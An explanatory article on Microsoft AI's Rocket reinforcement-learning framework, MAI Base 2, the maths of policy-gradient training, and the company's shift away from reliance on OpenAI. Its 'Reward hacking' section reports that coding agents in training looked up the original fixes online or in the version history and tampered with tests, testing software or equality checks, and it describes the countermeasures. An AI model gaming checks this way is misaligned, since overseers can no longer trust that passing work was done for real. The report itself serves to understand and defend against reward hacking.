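# Microsoft's Rocket reinforcement-learning framework and the MAI Base 2 model

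## What Rocket and MAI Base 2 are, and how reinforcement learning trains a language model

Rocket is software for running reinforcement learning on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft AI (MAI), the Microsoft division that Mustafa Suleyman leads, built it to train the company's own models. The division described Rocket publicly in late November 2026, while using it on MAI Base 2, a model with about three trillion parameters. According to Times of Oman's *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026), Microsoft AI said Rocket can support training runs of several weeks or months across thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The division also said that the training used no distillation from other companies' models, and that MAI Base 2 had recently passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate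 of reasoning tests.

Rocket runs the reinforcement learning that Microsoft applies to MAI Base 2 after pre-training. The company said in November that it built Rocket to "post-train" models. Rocket did not pre-train MAI Base 2, and Microsoft AI (2026) had already published a post on that work, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*, in mid-October. Any reasoning score therefore belongs to a later, post-trained version of the model. Some of the coverage confused the base model with this later version. According to the subheading of Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*, Rocket "powers" MAI Base 2, and MAI Base 2 has overtaken Claude.

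### From tokens to a base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. MAI-Base-1, the predecessor of MAI Base 2, has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Most of these parameters are also called weights.

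Pre-training does this with a very large body of text. At each position, the model computes its probabilities, and the training software compares them with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.25 means an error of about 1.39, 0.5 means 0.69, and 1 means zero. Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, then continued with another 3.55 trillion in "mid-training", which uses a larger share of science, maths and code.

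The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal and can continue almost any document but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because on many web pages one question is followed by others. According to Microsoft AI, these early stages give a model broad competence without specifying how it should behave, how it should solve long tasks, or how much computation it should use on an answer.

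### Post-training

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes it as the set of techniques that make a next-token predictor more useful for actual tasks. One technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on worked examples of good answers. Another is training on human preferences between answers. A third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, matters most for reasoning. It lets the model attempt problems and adjusts the model according to whether the attempts succeed.

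The boundary is blurry because many developers now include written-out reasoning in mid-training. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether a "true base model", with almost no ability to reason step by step, still exists. By contrast, Microsoft AI says it began reinforcement learning for its earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that had never trained on reasoning traces.

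Base models and post-trained models also need different tests. Microsoft AI tested MAI-Base-1 by measuring how well it predicted text held back from training. It tested MAI-Thinking-1, which came out of months of further work on the same base, on exams and coding tasks, and reported, for instance, 97.0% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It would be a mistake to credit MAI-Base-1 with that score, or to credit MAI Base 2 with the win over Claude Opus 4.8, which was achieved by a checkpoint from partway through a reinforcement-learning run.

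The reinforcement-learning run may well be the larger part of training. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 5% as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, by Lambert's figures. Beam, a model from October 2026, used more than 1.7 times as many for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Its pre-training took under four weeks on 6,144 chips, and its reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 chips, with over 100 million attempts at tasks. GPU-hours overstate the shift somewhat, since chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train on it. Still, a developer that can pre-train a model but can't keep a long reinforcement-learning run stable now lacks about half of what it needs.

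### Total and active parameters

MAI Base 2 has three trillion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them on any one token. Unlike an ordinary network, which runs every token through all of its weights, it is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token.

MAI-Base-1 has 512 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight of them. It has 962 billion parameters in total, which Microsoft AI rounds to a trillion, but only 34.7 billion, or 3.6%, are active, meaning that they take part in processing a given token. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to what it costs to run. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, because the next token may need any of the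 experts and all of them have to be ready.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of one that is already capable. Microsoft AI grants that this is the faster way to acquire abilities, but objects in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that an imitator remains tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. The company presents avoiding distillation as a design principle, but it also has an obvious commercial advantage, because Microsoft AI would find it harder to claim independence from a rival if its model had learned from that rival's outputs.

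In its November claim, Microsoft ruled out distillation only from third-party models. That is compatible with self-distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of its own earlier versions. Microsoft AI used self-distillation repeatedly for MAI-Thinking-1, including to carry over progress from a run that had broken down.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a way to score the model's attempts at them, because the model has no text to imitate.

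The system draws a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The model attempts it several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, is called a rollout. A grader then scores each rollout. On a maths problem, Microsoft AI's grader might give 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise.

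Each rollout is then given an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group (all the rollouts on the same task). Subtracting the average makes the training signal depend on how hard the task currently is for the model. If one rollout in sixteen succeeds, the success has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure only −0.06, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all sixteen succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

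Finally the trainer updates the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds the whole subject on one formula, the policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions). With the advantage as the score, it reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the model's weights, Δθ is the change to them, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The token the model picked is a, and s is the prompt and the rollout before that token. π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to a after s, and log is the natural logarithm. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, which is the direction of change in the weights that most steeply increases the expression after it. A is the advantage. The update makes the token more likely in that context if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and a larger A in either direction makes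 the update larger. The trainer adds up these contributions over every token of every rollout in a batch, then changes the weights by a small step.

The same formula describes pre-training, which is ordinary next-token prediction, if A is 1 for every token and the tokens come from human documents. In reinforcement learning, the tokens come from the model's own attempts, and training can make them either more or less likely.

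### A worked example

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 72. The model makes four attempts, or rollouts, which all begin with the same words and correctly factorise 72 as 2³ × 3². Rollouts 1 and 4 then add one to each exponent before multiplying and get 4 × 3 = 12, the correct answer. Rollouts 2 and 3 multiply the exponents without adding one and get 3 × 2 = 6.

| Rollout | Next move | Answer | Score | Advantage | Effect on its tokens |
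|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add one to each exponent | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | likelier |
| 2 | multiply the exponents | 6 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| 3 | multiply the exponents | 6 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| 4 | add one to each exponent | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | likelier |

The advantages are measured against the average score, which is 0.5. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, so rollouts 2 and 3 push down the probability of their factorisation even though it is correct. Rollouts 1 and 4 have the same opening and push its probability up by the same amount, so the four contributions cancel exactly, leaving only the effect on the tokens where the attempts diverge.

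For simplicity, assume the model has only two options at the fork, "add" and "multiply", each with a probability of 50%. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each option. The gradient of log π with respect to the chosen option's raw score is one minus that option's probability, or 0.5 here. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 to the raw score of "add" and −0.25 to that of "multiply". Each wrong rollout contributes the same amounts, because it chose "multiply" and has a negative advantage. Averaging the four rollouts and taking a step of size 0.1 raises the probability of "add" from 50% to about 51.2%. In a real network, the update changes billions of shared weights, so it also affects other problems where the same habit would help. Each step typically changes the probabilities only slightly, and runs need thousands of steps.

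The grader in this example checks only the final answer. A rollout that reached 12 through two errors that canceled out would also have an advantage of +0.5, so the update would reinforce the errors.

Microsoft AI's recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example that deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages to +1 and −1 without changing their signs.

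### Generator and trainer

Separate programs handle the model's attempts and its learning. The generator produces the rollouts, and the trainer computes the gradients and updates the weights. Rocket is the framework that connects them. It hands out tasks, collects the scored rollouts, passes them to the trainer and sends the new weights back to the generator. Microsoft AI had already named Rocket in its June 2026 report. The system described there used SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, as the generator, and YOLO, Microsoft's in-house training software, as the trainer. Microsoft had also used YOLO to pre-train MAI-Base-1.

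The division makes sense because the generator and trainer do different jobs. The generator produces text one token at a time, for a great many rollouts at once. The trainer receives the finished text, so it can process all the tokens together, but it must also work backwards through the network to compute the gradients. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that engineers give each job its own specialised execution path, and that the two paths can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights.

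This matters because the policy-gradient formula assumes that the model under training is the one that chose the tokens. When it is not, the standard correction is the importance ratio. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, define it for each token as

r = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the trainer computes for the token and μ(a | s) is the probability that the generator recorded when it sampled it. The trainer multiplies the token's contribution by r. The reasoning is that the generator picks a token with frequency μ, and μ × (π / μ) = π, so the reweighted tokens count, on average, as often as if the trainer's version of the model had picked them. In the divisor example, the generator recorded 0.5 for "add". If those rollouts reach the trainer one update late, when its probability is already 0.512, the ratio is about 1.02 for "add"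 and 0.98 for "multiply".

That gap comes from weight lag, the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights being trained. Lag arises because the generator keeps running while the trainer works, and Shen and colleagues report experiments with a lag of up to 64 updates. With no lag, the ratio should be exactly 1 for every token. If it still differs from 1, the cause is numerical mismatch, which means the generator and trainer have computed different probabilities from identical weights.

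## 2019 to May 2026: from reliance on OpenAI to training models in-house

Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI by trading money and computing power for technology. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, then a research organisation that needed a lot of capital to train its models. OpenAI chose to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Building a product was the more obvious option, OpenAI (2019) wrote, but would have changed its focus. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure, Microsoft's service for renting computing power.

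Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the billion could therefore come back to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology to Microsoft. The deal covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI then described as a system that would master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one human. Microsoft's announcement (2019) focused mostly on the supercomputers that the two companies would build together.

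Those supercomputers grew quickly. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres, believes the first major cluster, in Iowa, holds about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 there. Microsoft then built a second site in Arizona and added newer chips there in 2023, 2024 and 2025. By October 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

In return, Microsoft got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which it built into Copilot, its AI assistant, and resold on Azure. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a 20% share of revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Under this arrangement, Microsoft learned to build and run very large clusters, but most of the people who knew how to train leading models on them worked for OpenAI.

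### The limits on Microsoft's own research

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train. The cap was set in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suleyman told them that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Microsoft could still develop smaller language models, and models for images and voice, as Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes. The cap was probably the tighter restriction in practice, because arithmetic operations can be counted, while people can argue about what qualifies as AGI research.

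OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that decision might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune mentions reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Because its contract stopped it from building a full substitute, Microsoft depended on a supplier that could, in principle, cut it off.

Microsoft had started preparing to rely less on OpenAI well before the two companies renegotiated their agreement. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and much of the staff of Suleyman's start-up, Inflection AI, including Karén Simonyan, who became Microsoft AI's chief scientist. Fortune (2024) listed other signs of this shift: a $16 million investment in the French developer Mistral AI that February, and a report in The Information that Microsoft was working on a cheaper generative AI product that did not rely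 entirely on OpenAI's technology.

### Phi and MAI-1

Microsoft had its own language models, but some relied heavily on other developers' work. Microsoft distilled its Phi family of small models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. MAI-DS-R1 was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's R1. Such models can be useful and cheap to run, but they do little to make a developer independent, because it needs someone else's stronger model to make the next one.

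Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview for public testing on 28 August 2025 and called it the division's first foundation model trained end to end. (It is a different model from MAI-Base-1.) Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, pre-trained and post-trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It was meant for consumers' everyday questions, and Microsoft planned to use it for some text tasks in Copilot.

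The test took place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that the model had entered the text ranking at around 13th. In an interview with Nadella, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it was 36th by early November. A model can fall in the ranking without changing, because newer models can overtake it and early placings can shift as more votes come in. Still, a fall of about 23 places in about two months suggests that MAI-1-preview started some way behind the leaders.

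Nadella's defence was that the model was very small and trained on few chips to prove the team's basic competence. By scaling laws, the observed patterns by which models improve with more computation, the same team should do much better with more. That argument is reasonable but limited, because scaling laws describe what happens when a larger run works, and a team that has trained a small model has not yet shown that it can keep a far larger run from failing. The number of chips is also a poor guide to the total computation without the length of the run, which Microsoft's announcement did not give.

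### The contracts of October 2025 and April 2026

The companies loosened their ties in stages. In January 2025 they dropped OpenAI's obligation to use only Microsoft's cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The larger change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft supported the reorganisation and signed a new agreement. In the joint announcement, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had invested. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

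The most important clause for Microsoft's own models freed the company to pursue AGI independently, alone or with third parties. A revision on 27 April 2026 then ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | barred | allowed | no change announced |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | exclusive until AGI | exclusive until AGI; rights run through 2032 and include later models | non-exclusive, through 2032 |
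| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | no change announced |
| Which cloud hosts OpenAI's API | Azure | Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | a share of revenue | a share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

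(An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.)

The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's underlying technology as well as its finished products. Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to other technology, including model weights, architecture and fine-tuning code, so it could take a GPT model's weights and train them further on its own data. Nadella told Patel that it would do so.

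A narrower limit on computation remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as significantly larger than the systems behind the leading models at the time. The announcement attached no such condition to models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's intellectual property. This may be one reason for Microsoft AI to avoid distillation from OpenAI, besides the technical reasons it gives, though the company has not said so.

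The exclusive licence came under strain in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main cloud rivals. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and to be the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft said that the October terms stood and that the two companies' agreements had always allowed for such collaborations. Directions on Microsoft says that Microsoft also "made some noises about disputing" the deal but took no legal action.

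Two months later Microsoft gave up the exclusivity. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud provider, though it would normally bring them to Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as a payment on the OpenAI products that Microsoft resold. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share regardless of its technological progress, so a declaration of AGI could no longer stop those payments.

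Microsoft had released MAI-1-preview eight months before the April revision and had been free to pursue AGI since October. These dates don't fit well with *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, which treats the revision as the point when Microsoft's habit of building on rivals' models changed. The revision is better understood as lowering the value of the OpenAI licence, because Microsoft still had the models but its competitors could now sell them too.

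### What Microsoft meant by self-sufficiency

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. The team's founding essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), defines its goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Suleyman wanted systems that tend to specialise in particular domains and have limited autonomy, and proposed uses in medicine, clean energy and personal assistance. The main evidence of progress was MAI-DxO, which scored 85% on published diagnostic cases where, by Suleyman's account, human doctors score about 20% at most. But MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that coordinates models, so its score was little evidence of whether Microsoft could train a leading model itself.

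By the following April, Suleyman was defining superintelligence in much more commercial terms. He told Field (2026), in *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business*, that it was really about whether models could deliver "product value" for the millions of enterprises that depend on Microsoft.

"Self-sufficiency" also covered two different plans. In the November interview with Patel, Nadella planned to use OpenAI's models "to the maximum" for the next seven years and to build in-house models where they added something. Microsoft already had access to the GPT family, so he did not want to spend computing power on duplicating it. Suleyman went further in a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, summarised in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. He said that Microsoft had to develop its own foundation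 models at the "absolute frontier", using gigawatt-scale computing. General models of that kind would duplicate much of what OpenAI's models do.

By March, Nadella's public position had moved towards Suleyman's. A reorganisation gave day-to-day control of Copilot to Jacob Andreou, formerly of Snap, so that Suleyman could focus on models. In their memos to staff (*Announcing Copilot leadership update*), Nadella called progress on models critical to the company's next decade, and Suleyman promised "world class models" over the next five years.

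Both memos mention the cost of goods sold (COGS), here meaning what Microsoft spends to provide its AI services. Even with a licence to a model, Microsoft has to pay for the chips that run it, and using a large general model for a narrow task many millions of times is expensive. Microsoft's transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1, built by a ten-person team, is an example of the savings the company had in mind. Suleyman told Field that it ran at half the GPU cost of the other leading models.

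Nadella also told Patel that a company designing its own AI chips needs workloads for them, which its own models can provide. Microsoft's engineers could then design the chips and models to suit each other. OpenAI's models could serve some of this purpose too, since Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's chip designs, but Microsoft does not decide what OpenAI builds next.

Suleyman mostly discussed control in terms of human control over AI, and accepted that it might mean giving up some capability. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, thought the concern was genuine but also saw a business reason for it. Albergotti argued that Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extraordinarily reliable, because people still have to check unpredictable models in critical work.

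The case from supply is the simplest. Microsoft's licence runs out in 2032, and building a research group that can replace it takes years.

### Doubts about catching up

Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft's model was so far behind when the company could have distilled OpenAI's models or copied their code. Nadella answered that there was no point in duplicating them. That explains why Microsoft had spent so little, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft could catch up once it spent more.

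Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, pressed that point in the same interview. He asked what would make anyone confident that Microsoft could suddenly produce one of the top five models when its access to OpenAI's models ended. OpenAI and Google had made many of the field's breakthroughs. Microsoft's rivals were also hiring, and Patel estimated that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on talent. Nadella named researchers Microsoft had already hired, including Amar Subramanya, who had worked on post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5.

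Dwarkesh Patel also worried that the leader might become impossible to catch. If a model could learn on the job, and its developer could combine what all its copies learned, the most widely used model would keep pulling ahead. Nadella conceded that a single model would win if it saw all the data, but he thought this unlikely because customers were already using several models for coding and would want different ones in different countries and industries. His argument supports Microsoft's business of hosting many companies' models better than it supports training its own. If several good models coexist, Microsoft can also buy from several suppliers, and it was already using Anthropic's models in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant.

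There was also some doubt about demand. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paying users, about 3% of Microsoft's office software users. Copilot had used OpenAI's models from the start, so access to a leading model had not been enough to win over most of them, and it was unclear whether owning one would be enough.

At the team's launch, Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. In April 2026, Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). The in-house models it put on general commercial sale that month produced speech, transcripts and images. Its first in-house reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came in June.

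## June 2026: the reinforcement-learning method behind MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 at Microsoft's Build conference in early June 2026, with a technical report of more than 100 pages. The report is the fullest public account of how the division does reinforcement learning with Rocket. Microsoft AI calls the whole process of building data, tasks, graders and tests a "hill-climbing machine" and plans to reuse it on later models. The method in the report is therefore the best guide to what Microsoft is doing with MAI Base 2, though the details may have changed since.

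A developer that distills starts reinforcement learning with a model that already produces something like a chain of thought, and only has to improve it. MAI-Thinking-1 did not start from such a model. According to Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, this meant worse early attempts, noisier scores, more computation spent on long attempts, and more ways for a run to collapse before its scores rise. To get started, Microsoft AI used a prompt, with wording taken from DeepSeek's work on R1, that told the model to think first and to mark off its reasoning from its answer.

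### The objective

Microsoft AI adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same task, as in the divisor example, and limits how far the model can move away from the version that produced the rollouts. For each token, the trainer computes

min( r · A, clip(r, low, high) · A )

where r is the importance ratio and A is the advantage. The clip function replaces r with the lower limit if r is below it, and with the upper limit if r is above it. The trainer averages this quantity over every token in the batch and changes the weights to increase the average.

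If a token has an advantage of +1 and the upper limit is 2.5, the updates raise the token's probability until it is 2.5 times what the generator recorded. Beyond that point the clipped term no longer changes with the weights, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. The lower limit does the same for tokens with negative advantages. Microsoft AI set it at 0.4, so the trainer stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen to 40% of the recorded value.

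The upper limit was hard to set. When it was too high, the model's entropy exploded, meaning its choice of tokens became increasingly random. When it was too low, the entropy collapsed, leaving too little variety in the model's attempts for it to learn from. Microsoft AI therefore made the limit adjustable, setting it to 2.5 + k, where k starts at 0 and can rise to 2.5. After each step, the trainer estimates the entropy per token. If it is below 0.3, k rises by 0.25, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. If it is above 0.3, k falls by 0.25. An entropy of 0.3 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 1.35 equally likely tokens. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective, the more common remedy, worked less well.

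Microsoft AI also limited some updates that GRPO deliberately leaves unclipped. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 and the trainer's probability for it is 1,000 times the generator's. Then r · A is −1,000, which is smaller than the clipped value, so the minimum selects it and the token affects the weights 1,000 times as strongly as an ordinary one. The original reasoning was that such an update at least moves the weights in the right direction. But Microsoft AI found that these cases sometimes led to "catastrophic gradient-norm spikes", or sudden, enormous updates. It therefore set a maximum ratio of 50 for all tokens, and any token above it contributes nothing to the update.

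### Which attempts the model learns from

Most tasks waste computation at any given moment because the model always solves them or never does. Rocket therefore starts with 16 rollouts per task and continues only if 1 to 12 of them (5% to 80%) succeed. It then generates a full group of 128 and keeps the group only if 10% to 80% succeed. The early test takes little computation but is imprecise. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, it has about a 19% chance of failing all 16 attempts, in which case Rocket drops the problem.

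In the remaining groups, a rollout with the rarer outcome carries more weight because its score is further from the group's average. When the grader awards only 1 or 0 and 10% of rollouts succeed, dividing each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +3 and each failure −0.33. At an 80% success rate, the advantages are +0.5 and −2, so each failure counts four times as much as each success.

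The generator also uses top-p sampling, which means it picks each token only from the most likely ones that together hold 97% of the probability. When Microsoft AI let the trainer keep adjusting the excluded tokens' probabilities, runs could diverge within a few steps. The trainer now reuses the generator's list of excluded tokens and gives them a probability of zero.

Microsoft AI limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first, then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. The low initial limit saves computation because the model rarely needs long reasoning early in training. Longer rollouts, which tend to be attempts at the hardest problems, have more weight lag because the trainer keeps training while the generator finishes them. The trainer takes five steps between updates to the generator's weights and discards any rollout more than eight such updates, or 40 steps, out of date. Microsoft AI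 also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by a tenth at the longer lengths.

### How rollouts earn their scores

All the runs used the same basic formula for a rollout's score:

R = R_task + 0.5 · R_lang − 0.25 · R_len

R_task is the grader's result for the task. R_lang starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the reasoning, reaching zero at 200 words. Microsoft AI added R_lang because the model began mixing non-English words into its reasoning as rollouts grew longer, which coincided with spikes in the mismatch between the generator and the trainer.

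R_len is the task's success rate multiplied by the fraction of the length limit that the rollout used. A rollout that uses the whole limit loses 0.2 points on a problem with an 80% success rate, but only 0.025 on one with a 10% success rate. This discourages padding on easy problems and leaves room to explore on hard ones. Microsoft AI dropped the penalty when it raised the limit to 128,000 tokens.

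With these weights, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, at least where the grader awards 1 or 0. Even the worst-written correct answer, at full length and full of foreign words, would get 0.8, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.5 however well it is written.

### Three specialists

Microsoft AI trained three models separately so that its teams could work in parallel, and gave each one different tasks and graders.

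The longest run covered science, maths and competition programming. Microsoft AI processed millions of documents, including textbooks, academic papers and competition archives, into more than five million problems with checkable answers, 58.5% of them in maths. Language models rewrote most of the multiple-choice questions and proofs as open-ended problems, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question and proofs are hard to grade automatically. Wrong answer keys would reward errors, so when the strongest solver rarely matched the official answer, an AI judge compared that answer with the solver's most common one without being told which was which. Microsoft AI removed the problem if the judge chose the solver's answer. A separate set of 160,000 programming problems came with test cases.

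The second specialist learned to act as an agent, mainly on software. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million that met its criteria, including a link to a reported issue. An AI agent then tried to rebuild each project as it stood before the change. Of the 4.87 million, 265,617 (5.5%) passed all the checks and became tasks. In each task, the model gets a description of the problem, a command line and a tool for editing files. The grader runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both times, to catch patches that break something else. Microsoft AI also generated more than 150 artificial environments for general tool use, such as travel booking, with 130,000 tasks.

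The agentic run also included maths and science problems, which made training more stable and improved the model's coding and tool use. The agentic tasks did not affect the model's performance in maths and science.

The third specialist was trained for helpfulness and safety, where correct answers are harder to define. Its scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences, AI judges with written criteria, and automatic checks on instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". Adding these scores together would have let good writing compensate for dangerous content. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's policies still received at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. Microsoft AI therefore gave unsafe responses the minimum score, however good they were otherwise. For factual questions, a confident wrong answer received the heaviest penalty, and declining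 to answer was neutral.

Excerpts from the model's reasoning suggest what it learned in these runs. One problem from AIME 2024 requires finding three values of a number k and adding them up. A weaker version of the model guessed at the values and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checked each one, rejected 512, and reached the correct total of 240. In software tasks, stronger versions ran the project's unit tests, while weaker ones only looked over their changes. Microsoft AI chose these examples, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurred.

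### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The coding agent had many opportunities to do this because its tasks came from public projects whose fixes were already online. Microsoft AI used a language model to flag suspicious rollouts and had people review them. Some agents searched the internet for the original fix, so Microsoft AI cut off network access or restricted it to what the task needed. Others looked in the project's local version history, where the fix was still stored. Microsoft AI deleted only the history after the task's starting point, because a programmer can legitimately use the earlier history.

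Agents also tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI hides the new tests until grading and restores any test files that the agent has changed. An agent can still, for instance, alter the testing software itself or change how the program decides that two values are equal. Microsoft AI concedes that such tricks are "not easily prevented" by these measures and relies on continued monitoring for them.

For the subjective tasks, the style judges give scores of only 0, 1 or 2. Microsoft AI found that this coarse scale was harder for the model to exploit than finer scales or criteria written for each prompt.

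### Merging the specialists

Microsoft AI combined the three specialists by supervised fine-tuning of a single model on rollouts from all of them. Maths, science and competition code supplied 56% of the examples, agentic tasks 11%, and helpfulness and safety 33%. Helpfulness and safety made up only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning about maths and code takes much more text. Microsoft AI found that the balance of examples mattered and that the imbalance in tokens did no harm in practice.

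A short final round of reinforcement learning then improved the model's safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI kept some maths, science and coding problems in this round because the model's performance on complex reasoning slowly declined without them.

Huang (2026), in *Microsoft's Approach to LLM*, worries that merging the specialists weakens each one's best skills, and considers it an open question whether the final round restores them. The decline is some evidence for this worry, because it shows that training on one kind of task could reduce performance on another. Microsoft AI responded by mixing the tasks, which limits further losses but doesn't show how much each specialist had already lost in the merger.

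### Collapses and restarts

Early in development, the effects of numerical mismatch could build up until a run diverged and the model's scores suddenly dropped. Restoring a checkpoint from before the drop often didn't help, because the instability had entered the weights many steps earlier.

Microsoft AI restarted these runs by self-distillation. It collected rollouts from a run, used them to fine-tune a mid-trained checkpoint that had not been through that run, and then continued reinforcement learning from the new model. The text of the rollouts passed on what the original model had learned about solving problems without carrying over its damaged weights. Microsoft AI used the same method to transfer its progress to newer base models, and could filter out rollouts that showed reward hacking.

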